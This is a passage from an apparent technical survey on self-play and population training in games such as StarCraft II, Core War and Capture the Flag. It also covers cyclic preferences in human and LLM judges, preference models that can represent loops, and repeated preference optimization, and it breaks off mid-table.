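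Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals did not find a strategy that consistently beats the agent. The 20 games support this, but the agent's win rates were falling, so another 20 might have ended differently. The agent looked clearly superior in the early games and about even by the end, which shows how much an evaluation can miss when the opponents have never played the agent before.

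### Digital Red Queen

The AlphaStar experiments changed several things at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of the number of past opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied that number directly. They used a language model to write programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and only the programs evolved.

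In Core War, programs called warriors share a computer memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent. One common attack is to scatter copies of an instruction through memory that halts whichever program executes it. The last warrior running wins.

Kumar and colleagues began each run with one human-written warrior. In every round, they searched for a new warrior that did well against earlier champions, and the winner became the next champion. The search repeatedly picked a stored warrior and asked GPT-4.1 mini to improve it. To avoid filling the store with near-copies, it kept the best warrior for each combination of the number of parallel processes started and the amount of memory touched. When the researchers kept only a single best warrior instead, the search did markedly worse.

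A single round produces specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran one search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96% of these warriors, but each program beat or tied only 28% on average.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. A new warrior faced only the latest champion in the version with the shortest memory, and up to the last ten in the version with the longest. Lengthening the memory from one champion to ten cut the number of three-way loops among champions by 77%. Some reduction was likely, because a warrior selected to do well against ten predecessors should lose to fewer of them. It was not guaranteed, because selection used battles with all the opponents present at once, while the loops were counted in one-on-one battles.

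Progress against outsiders did not require fewer loops. Kumar and colleagues tested champions against 317 human-written warriors and counted the share that each one beat or tied. This share rose over the rounds at every memory length, including a memory of one. Their best example is a warrior that beat 80% of the human-written ones.

The split into transitive and cyclic parts showed that a line of champions can keep losing to some of its ancestors while its average result against a wide pool improves. But even in the runs with a memory of one, every search started from all the earlier champions, so new warriors could build on old ideas after those champions had stopped serving as opponents. The experiment therefore shows that progress can continue with a short list of opponents, but it did not test what happens when developers discard old versions.

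Champions from independent runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its results against every human-written warrior, and these profiles drew closer together across the 96 runs. The spread of the champions' source code, measured with a model that turns text into lists of numbers, stayed about the same. The runs seem to have found similar all-round behaviour through different programs, as separate animal lineages have evolved eyes.

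The tendency towards a common behaviour was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. The fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions also changed less from round to round as a run went on, but this is partly an effect of the method. When a new warrior faces every earlier champion, each added champion changes the set of opponents less than the one before, just as each new move in fictitious play has less effect on the average.

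### The cost of keeping old opponents

AlphaStar's network has 139 million weights, so 900 saved versions at standard precision would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. But playing them all against each other would take a lot of computation. The 900 players form about 405,000 pairings, and 100 games for each would make 40 million games before any training took place. For games with more than two players, the table of results grows much faster, since it needs an entry for every combination of policies.

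*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaStar's three kinds of agent greatly increased the computing it needed. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, and all twelve used the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the hardware went to agents whose only purpose was to improve the other three. In the smaller experiment, the main agent was rated nearly 300 Elo points lower without exploiters.

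The number of old opponents a program needs depends on the game. According to the spinning top account, a program that already plays well needs few, because loops are shorter near the top. Nobody can measure the number needed in advance for a game as large as StarCraft II, so developers set the share of past opponents by experiment. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains the 20% as protection against learning only the narrow set of strategies needed to beat the previous version. Each time the current agent beat an old version, that version became less likely to be chosen again, so the oldest opponents almost disappeared from training during rapid improvement.

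## Populations of models trained side by side: what keeps them different

Much of a league's variety comes from its saved agents, which no longer change. Agents that are still training may all drift towards the same way of playing, especially if training replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones, as the most common method for training a population does.

### How population-based training works

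Every training run depends on settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Good settings are hard to guess, and the best ones can change during a run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed training many models in parallel while copying the better ones and varying their settings.

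Each model starts with its own random weights and settings and trains alone for a while. The program then scores it. In one version of the method, the program overwrites a model that scores in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random model from the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2. Training resumes, and the process repeats until the end of the run, when the developer keeps the best model.

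With 40 agents on a set of 3D tasks, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance using the method and 93% when the agents trained separately. Small populations gained less. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the best of 80 agents scored 9,001 with copying and 6,506 without it, but with ten agents the scores were 5,509 with copying and 5,635 without it. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that the method is greedy, so a small population can lose its variety and get stuck.

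### Copying is selection

Copying good models over bad ones is a form of natural selection, and it reduces the variation it acts on. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments. In each, all the final models descended from a single initial model, although some other families had lasted a long time. As they point out, the number of initial models with remaining descendants can never increase.

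The winning founder was not necessarily better than the others. In one of these experiments, 45 image generators each had about 200 opportunities to copy. If they had all been equally good and ranked at random, one founder's descendants would still have taken over after roughly 150 rounds on average. Real differences in quality speed this up.

Two copies of a model can become different as they continue training. But the multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 directly restore variety only in the settings that control how a model learns. They restore variety in behaviour only if different settings happen to lead to different behaviour.

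*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) measured how copying affected eight language models learning to solve logic puzzles. The table gives their average test accuracy late in training, and the gap in percentage points between the models that ranked best and worst on separate validation puzzles.

| Training | Average, good initial settings | Gap | Average, poor initial settings | Gap |
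|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 75.4% | 5.0 | 40.9% | 19.2 |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 0.2 | 70.1% | 0.8 |
| Copying and varied settings | 77.6% | 1.1 | 76.4% | 1.0 |

Copying almost eliminated the gap, mainly by improving the weaker models. With good initial settings, the best model did barely better than it would have alone (78.1% against 78.0%). Varying the settings mattered only when the initial ones were poor. Models with equal scores may still have solved different puzzles, but Xu and colleagues warn that copying weights too often reduces diversity. Their program therefore overwrites only models that are far behind the best one. A low-ranked model that is closer to the best keeps its weights and gets new settings.

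These models were all scored on the same test and never played each other, so there was no loop among them and discarding the worst did little harm. In a game with loops, the discarded model might be the only one that can beat a particular opponent.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, on a new randomly generated map each game. The agents learned from the pixels on the screen and the points they scored.

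For each game, the program drew one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with Elo ratings similar to the first's. An evenly matched agent was about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as one the first agent would beat 67% of the time, and seven times as likely as one it would beat 83% of the time. The program then split the four into teams at random. This was meant to keep results uncertain enough to learn from while giving each agent a variety of teammates and opponents.

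A five-minute game involves 4,500 actions per player, so the final result is weak evidence of which actions were good. The agents therefore also earned rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Each agent had its own weights for these rewards, and the weights evolved along with its other settings. The program periodically compared two agents' Elo ratings, and the loser could inherit the winner's network, reward weights and settings, with occasional changes of 20%. The reward for picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

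After about 450,000 games, the agents played in tournaments with 40 people experienced in such games. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. The agents' faster reactions and better aim explain part of this difference. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people.

Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, after six hours they could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice. The agents evidently still had predictable habits after playing against the rest of the population, but people needed a fixed map to exploit those habits.

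It is hard to tell how much the population contributed. Self-play agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested trained agents on fetching flags with no opponents present. Agents trained by self-play with the game's standard points fetched 9 flags per match. Agents trained in a population with the same points fetched 14, the same as the game's scripted bots. Evolved rewards raised this to 23, and a more elaborate network raised it to 37. The rise from 9 to 14 reflects copying and adaptive settings as well as new teammates and opponents, so it does not isolate the benefit of variety. The test also does not measure whether an agent is robust against opponents. The paper lists the difficulty of maintaining diversity as one of the method's limitations.

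### Why a loop does not keep learners apart

In a loop, the strategy that beats the most common one does well and spreads. Among bacteria, this preserves variety only under certain conditions, and replacing losers with copies of winners does not meet them.

Copying by Elo rating can remove an agent that beats a higher-rated one. Suppose agent A beats agent B 70% of the time but does badly against everyone else. B has the higher rating, so the Elo formula predicts that B would beat A, and the program may overwrite A with a copy of B.

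Learning, which bacteria in a dish mostly lack, can also make the members of a population alike. If 20 of 30 agents play rock and the rest are split evenly between paper and scissors, paper is the best response for all 30, and training pushes them all towards it. Once most of them play paper, training pushes them all towards scissors. The population can cycle through the three strategies together, with its members nearly alike at every moment. Variety is valuable in such a cycle because any single strategy can be beaten, but learners that face the same opponents still have the same best response.

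The AlphaStar league showed that StarCraft II contains a great many loops, but a smaller copy of that league still lost its variety. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Chinese company Tencent built this copy with one main agent and four exploiters, all playing Zerg, one of the game's three races, on a single map. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days almost the whole league was building the same five types of unit. An earlier run with a different network lasted more than 20 days and ended with much the same units.

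Han and colleagues trace the problem largely to a shortage of computing power. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted from an imitation of human play and could catch up with the main agents in the time they had. Tencent's system processed training data about 50 times more slowly, so giving its exploiters as much practice would have taken more than ten days per restart. With less practice, they were too weak to threaten the main agent. AlphaStar also encouraged variety by giving agents a summary of a human game to follow, but in Tencent's league this summary gradually lost its influence. Finally, games between two Zerg players offer fewer strategies to discover.

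As a remedy, the researchers added variety from human play. They retrained the imitation model on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from the six resulting models. To preserve variety, other exploiters continued from earlier ones instead of restarting. One type continued from the exploiter with the best record against the main agent. Another was set to continue from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, which kept several lines of strategy going at once.

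The new league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent changed its army to suit its opponent. When it faced flying Mutalisks, for example, it built many Hydralisks, which are strong against them. This behavior came partly from the varied opponents and partly from a rule the researchers had written that encouraged such a response during training.

Han and colleagues compared the two leagues by counting units and buildings, so their comparison does not show how much strength the extra variety added. They also found that AlphaStar's own Zerg agent built only four types of unit in its games against human Zerg players. They suggest that other strategies may be hard to discover in this match-up, or may be unnecessary for the best play. If they are unnecessary, the copied league had lost little of value.

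### Which differences count

Balduzzi and colleagues designed effective diversity to ignore differences that do not affect results between strong players. To calculate it, take the population's equilibrium mixture and draw two members from it at random. Record how far the first member's win rate against the second is above 50%, or zero if it is not above 50%. Effective diversity is the average over all such draws:

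effective diversity = sum over all pairs (i, j) of p_i × p_j × max(0, win rate of i against j − 50%)

Here p_i is the weight of member i in the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the formula uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

The table adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, identical to scissors except that it beats paper 90% of the time instead of always.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors | against near-copy |
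|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Near-copy | 0% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Without the near-copy, each strategy has a weight of one third. The first member drawn beats the second a third of the time, by the full 50 points, so effective diversity is 16.7 points. The near-copy wins only 46.7% on average against this mixture, so it gets no weight in the equilibrium. Adding it leaves effective diversity at 16.7 points, even though the number of members rises from three to four. An exact copy of scissors would share the original's weight and also leave effective diversity unchanged.

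The measure can also overlook useful variety. If a fifth model beats each of these four 51% of the time, it takes all the weight and effective diversity drops to zero. Yet the population still contains paper, which wins every game against an opponent who always plays rock, while the fifth model wins just over half. Effective diversity describes what a population needs against the best possible opposition, and is less informative about how well it could exploit a weak opponent.

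### Training each agent on its strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues turned the measure into a training rule. Each agent in the equilibrium trains only against the members it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock trains against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock, so the three agents have different opponents and targets.

Training each agent on its weaknesses would make the agents more alike, even though it seems more natural. Rock would have to learn to beat paper, so it would become more like scissors. Paper would become more like rock, and scissors more like paper. In the disc game, all three would move towards the centre, where every result is a tie.

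The rule also avoids a weakness of double oracle, which trains each new agent against the equilibrium mixture. Three agents evenly spaced around the centre of the disc form a mixture that no agent can beat, so double oracle stops there, even if each wins by only a narrow margin. Training on strengths pushes them outwards, where they beat the same opponents by wider margins.

In Blotto and Lotto, the populations trained by this rule beat those from double oracle, fictitious play and self-play when each population used its best mixture of agents and every method had the same number of training calls. However, both games have unusually strong loops, and the comparison favours a method that produces good mixtures. The rule deliberately leaves each agent's weaknesses in place, so it is less useful to a developer who will release only one model. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that if every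 agent has some peculiar flaw, the rule can fill the population with specialists that each exploit one flaw and are good for nothing else.

### Archives of different behaviour

Another approach is to let models compete only with others that behave similarly. In MAP-Elites, the best-known version, the developer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. For a walking robot, the features might be the share of time each foot is on the ground. An archive keeps the best example found in each cell, so a fast runner cannot displace a slower robot that hops. The program that evolved Core War warriors in the previous section used such an archive within each round.

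Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and four give 10,000. Training effort is spread thinly over the cells, and many of the stored agents are poor. In tests on simulated robots, Hedayatian and colleagues normally excluded agents that scored less than 10% of the best score. They had to raise this threshold to 25% for a four-legged robot, because robots that stood still with different feet on the ground earned enough points for staying upright to pass the lower one. These robots were diverse by the chosen features, but none of them could walk.

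Their own method uses no archive. It trains a small population and rewards each agent for moving away from the behaviour of similar agents, especially successful ones. They tested it on the submarine game Seaquest, in which the agents did not compete with each other. Agents trained separately all stayed near the sea floor. With the new reward, some moved to shallower water, and in four of five runs the best agent in the population operated just below the surface and outscored every separately trained agent.

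### Language models trained together

Hedayatian and colleagues also applied their method to groups of five language models learning to solve mathematics problems. They measured variety by the effective number of different behaviours, which is 1 if all five models behave alike and 5 if they have nothing in common. Models trained separately scored only about 1.04, so a group can become uniform without any copying. The reward for being different raised the score to 1.85 for one base model and 2.57 for another, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

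The features Hedayatian and colleagues chose were the use of program code, explicit checking, mathematical symbols and formatted lists. The models learned to write in different styles, and a simple classifier could identify which of the five had written a solution more than 80% of the time. But together they solved no more problems than a group that had trained separately. If the models had learned different methods, they would probably have solved different problems and covered more as a group. The researchers acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation.

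The benefit of variety is clearer when the population serves as training partners. *PopGen* (2026) generates a range of partners for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, then trains an agent to work with them. Larger sets of partners were more varied, and agents trained with them adapted better to new partners. Adding a fourth partner improved performance by 34%. According to the paper, simply pushing for more variety tends to produce worse partners.

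*PopuLoRA* (2026) comes closer to competition by training language models as teachers, which set reasoning problems, and students, which solve them. When a single model did both jobs, it settled on problems it could nearly always solve. One teacher and one student were enough to prevent this, and they beat the single model on most benchmarks, so a good part of the benefit comes from separating the roles. With four or eight of each, the rewards rose and fell in more pronounced waves, which the paper describes as an arms race. Eight of each did not help on every benchmark.

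Students' success could rise and fall in these waves because the models were going round a loop, or because teachers kept finding harder problems and students kept catching up. Testing saved students on problems from much earlier and much later teachers, as biologists do with hosts and parasites, would help to distinguish the two.

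## Where cyclic preferences between answers come from, and how common they are

The rules of a game determine who wins, but when two language models answer the same prompt, a person or another model has to choose between the answers. A cycle can therefore come from the judging as well as from the competitors. It can arise because people disagree, one judge weighs several qualities, or a judge makes errors.

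### A majority can loop when its members do not

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same question. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this problem in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

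Three annotators can rank three answers in 216 different combinations, and in 12 of these the majority preference forms a loop. If the annotators ranked at random, loops would occur 5.6% of the time. Annotators who mostly agree produce fewer loops.

A model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a preference cycle, so it replaces the cycle with a ranking. Developers usually fit Bradley-Terry scores to preference data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, these scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

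In the example, all three answers tie at 50%. If 40% of annotators hold the first opinion, 35% the second and 25% the third, B ranks first with 55%, ahead of A with 52.5% and C with 42.5%, even though 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

Answers can form a loop even when one answer beats all the others. For example, three mediocre answers can form a loop while a fourth beats them all. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a loop if no answer beats all the others.

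### One person weighing several qualities

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that one person's choices can form a cycle too. He offered students a series of gambles in which each small improvement in the odds came with a slightly smaller prize. When two gambles were close together in the series, some students ignored the difference in odds and took the larger prize. When the gambles were far apart, the same students took the better odds, which completed the cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

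A judge who ignores small differences in accuracy can end up with cyclic preferences between answers. Suppose the judge picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy scores differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the clearer one. Answer A scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, B scores 7 and 7, and C scores 8 and 5. The judge prefers A to B and B to C for clarity, but C to A for accuracy.

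Cycles can also arise when models are compared on several measures at once. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two models did better on each subject of an exam-style benchmark. It concludes that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency both count. However, the search tried all 20 sets of three measures out of six, and it counted a subject as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle under any of those sets. The result therefore shows how easily one can find a cycle, but gives little information about how often three given models form one.

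### Two judge models and 20 competitors

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees each pair once, with the two answers in random order, its verdicts are random and, on average, a quarter of all sets of three answers form a cycle.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured cyclic preferences in two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared 20 language models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting preferences, counting an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

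The table gives the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts for four trios of models. "All" includes violations that involve ties, and "loops" includes only strict loops.

| Models, from strongest to weakest | GPT-4-Turbo, all | GPT-4-Turbo, loops | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all | GPT-3.5-Turbo, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large gap, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
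| Small gap, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With the stronger judge, violations of transitivity were most common among models of similar ability. The weaker judge had a high rate whether or not the models were similar, but hardly any of its violations were cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts. When a judge picks the first answer in both orders, averaging the two verdicts gives a tie, and a mixture of ties and wins often breaks transitivity.

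If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge may reasonably call both pairs ties but still prefer A to C, because that difference is large enough to notice. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern, as well as loops, as a violation of transitivity, so a high published rate of non-transitivity need not mean many loops.

Answer order also contributed heavily to the stronger judge's violations. In the trio with two small gaps, there were 217 instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo kept all three preferences when the order changed, and only one of these was non-transitive. On the other 588, at least one preference changed with the order, and 67 of these were non-transitive. Asking the judge to reason in writing before choosing made it less sensitive to order, but the number of strict loops rose from 23 to 47. With a checklist of criteria, the number stayed at 23.

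Xu and colleagues found no strict loop between whole models. When they instead used a single verdict per instruction, with the answer order chosen at random, a loop appeared. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings still depended on the baseline, the fixed opponent that AlpacaEval uses to score every model. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of these changes must be noise, because a win rate over 805 instructions has a sampling error of up to 1.8 points and several models were closer than that. But some gaps were larger. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

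### Why loops on single prompts disappear in the total

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on one prompt, and the loop runs the other way on the next, every pairing is tied over the two prompts. Loops that all run the same way also have little effect on overall win rates when they are rare. For example, if the models rank A, B, C on 60% of prompts, rank in reverse on 37%, and form the first loop on 3%, then A beats B on 63% of prompts, B beats C on 63%, and A still beats C on 60%.

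The totals across prompts can also contain a loop when no single prompt does, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, with prompts in place of voters. This happens if the models rank A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. The absence of loops between whole models in Xu and colleagues' data therefore also requires the models' rankings to be largely similar across prompts.

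### Newer judges

Judges tested in 2026 produced loops at similarly low rates in two studies of summaries. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, the share of trios of summaries that formed loops ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1.

Even so, between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one loop. Rare loops can affect this many documents because eight summaries form 56 trios. If 0.8% of trios formed loops independently, about 36% of documents would contain one, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found for Llama. Mistral's loops were much more concentrated. They affected half the documents, whereas independent loops would have affected about 90%, and in one document 30% of the trios formed loops.

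Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, applied a stricter filter, keeping only trios of summaries in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the summaries changed. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles, with the summaries cut to about the same length. When ties were not allowed, changing the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Of the trios that passed the filter, between 0% and 1.7% formed loops.

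The filter left as few as 117 of 800 trios, and finding no loops in 117 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter also removed the close comparisons, where a judge with several criteria would be most likely to produce loops. The result shows that a judge's firm preferences are nearly always transitive, but the test could have missed real loops among similar answers.

More capable models may have cyclic preferences less often. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models choosing between items based on Quora questions. Excluding models with a strong position bias changed the correlation to −0.60. In a second set of choices, about work tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

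### Separating loops from noise

Noisy verdicts can create many loops even when the underlying order is transitive. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would then prefer A to C about 84% of the time. With one verdict per pair, about 15% of such trios would form a loop by chance.

Repeating the comparisons helps identify real loops, because they should recur. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a low number of loops doesn't prove a judge is reliable. A judge that put the candidates in a random order on each run and answered according to that order would never produce a loop, but its ranking would change from run to run. Of the three language models they tested on ranking people for homelessness services and emergency care, Llama had the fewest loops, while Qwen gave the most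 stable rankings.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the choices of seven language models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks, in both orders and with four prompt wordings. Under a single ranking, if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this rule, then simulated 1,000 data sets from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even within a single prompt wording and order.

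The test rejects a single noisy ranking, but preferences can break its rule without forming a loop. The 55-and-95 example in the first section breaks the rule even though its order is transitive.

Chawla and colleagues found individual loops. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

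One proposed explanation is that a language model behaves like a mixture of several consistent rankings, which would make its cycles a form of Condorcet's problem inside one model. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking in most cases. The same pattern appeared in questions of fact, where it probably reflects patchy knowledge. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about the population of Denver, and trios that included Denver violated transitivity more than twice as often as average.

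### Few measurements of human loops

Common collections of human preferences are poorly suited to counting loops. The human annotations for AlpacaEval cover only two answers per question, so there are no trios to check. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but it tests judge models for transitivity, not people. It takes most of its data from sites such as Reddit and treats the higher-scoring of two comments as the preferred one. Preferences derived from scores this way cannot form a loop, even if the readers' own preferences did.

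The evidence is better for the disagreement that could cause loops. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Choices in the largest component, with a weight of 59%, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Those in another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A third component had the remaining 15%. Groups that differ this much could, but would not necessarily, produce a majority loop.

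### Removing non-transitive verdicts from training data

Developers often train small judge models on the verdicts of larger ones, so a small judge can inherit the larger one's loops. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to prevent this. They collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max and grouped answers that belonged to the same loops. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which made up about 20% of the data.

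On their measure, non-transitivity fell from 64.3% in small judges trained on all the data to 50.5% in those trained on the filtered data. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect. Filtering raised agreement with human annotators from 66.5% to 67.1%, so it made the judges more consistent but only slightly more accurate.

These percentages look far higher than Xu and colleagues' because the measure is different. Yu and colleagues count every answer that belongs to a group connected by loops, and if a verdict changes with the order in which the judge sees two answers, they treat it as a tie that links the answers in both directions. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it ties the best with the worst, all seven are connected and the measure gives 100%.

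### How a preference model represents a loop

Developers also train preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would choose. The standard kind gives each answer y a score r(y) and computes

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section. The logistic curve turns s into a probability, and no set of scores can produce a loop.

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector, v instead:

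s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

W is a fixed table of numbers arranged so that swapping A and B reverses the sign of s. With two numbers per answer, the formula becomes v₁(A)v₂(B) − v₂(A)v₁(B), which is the disc game from the section on self-play. If three answers are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time (s = 0.87). The model computes one vector per answer, so it doesn't have to process every pair of answers together.

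Two numbers are not enough to add a fourth answer that beats all three. An answer on the disc beats only those less than half a turn away on one side, and three evenly spaced answers never all fall within that half. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer vectors can represent some combinations of a loop and a dominant answer, but that no fixed length is enough for every loop. Its hybrid model adds the two kinds of score:

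s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

If the vectors have length 1 and W has the simple form above, the second part always lies between −1 and 1. So an answer whose single score is 2 points higher than every other answer's beats them all, whatever loop the others form.

On artificial data with a loop and a dominant answer, the hybrid learned both, while the General Preference Model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the loop. The gains on ordinary preferences were much smaller. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test in which a preference model usually must pick the best of four answers. Where the paper reports results for two vector lengths, the table shows the better one.

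| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the better alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Changes to details of its design had effects of similar size. Removing the part that adjusts the vectors to the prompt lowered its score by 1.14 points in one version and raised it by 0.37 in another. The paper emphasises the hybrid's lead on questions with several acceptable answers, but that lead is only about one percentage point.

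The test behind the 1.23 points mostly checks whether the best answer comes first, which a single score can express. A loop among the three worse answers would not affect the result. Human preferences could therefore be strongly cyclic without giving the hybrid much of an advantage, so the 1.23 points do not measure how cyclic they are.

The gain could come from something other than loops. In a purely cyclic part, the vectors should average zero, but in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Some answers therefore had an advantage over the typical answer, which is ordinary strength. According to the paper, its "cyclic" part may have learned some transitive information, which could account for part of the improvement.

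## Whether repeated preference optimization goes in circles

Developers often repeat preference optimization for several rounds. In each round, they sample answers from the current model, have people or a judge model compare them, and train the model to make the winners more likely. The next round starts from the updated model. This is a form of self-play, because a model's answers compete with one another. If the judge's preferences form a loop, training could cycle through the same kinds of answers.

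Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from an idealized version of this process. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let w(y) be that answer's average win rate against answers drawn from the current model. One step of training gives

new p(y) = p(y) × exp(η w(y)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the probability of an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons grows by about 11% relative to that of an answer that wins 50%.

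A model's average win rate against itself is always 50%. For small η, the probability p(y) of each answer y therefore changes by about η × p(y) × (w(y) − 0.5). This is the replicator equation in discrete steps, with answers in place of types.

### Three answers in a loop

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Every margin is then c = 0.3 above even, and the win rates against the current model are

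w(A) = 0.5 + 0.3 (p(B) − p(C))

w(B) = 0.5 + 0.3 (p(C) − p(A))

w(C) = 0.5 + 0.3 (p(A) − p(B))

In the Nash equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time. The table follows a model that starts fairly close to this mixture, with η = 1. The last column shows how often a rival would win if it always gave the best reply.

| Step | A | B | C | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
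| 3 | 39.3% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 53.5% |
| 12 | 29.7% | 29.0% | 41.3% | 53.5% |
| 25 | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.1% | 54.5% |
| 37 | 44.8% | 27.6% | 27.5% | 55.2% |

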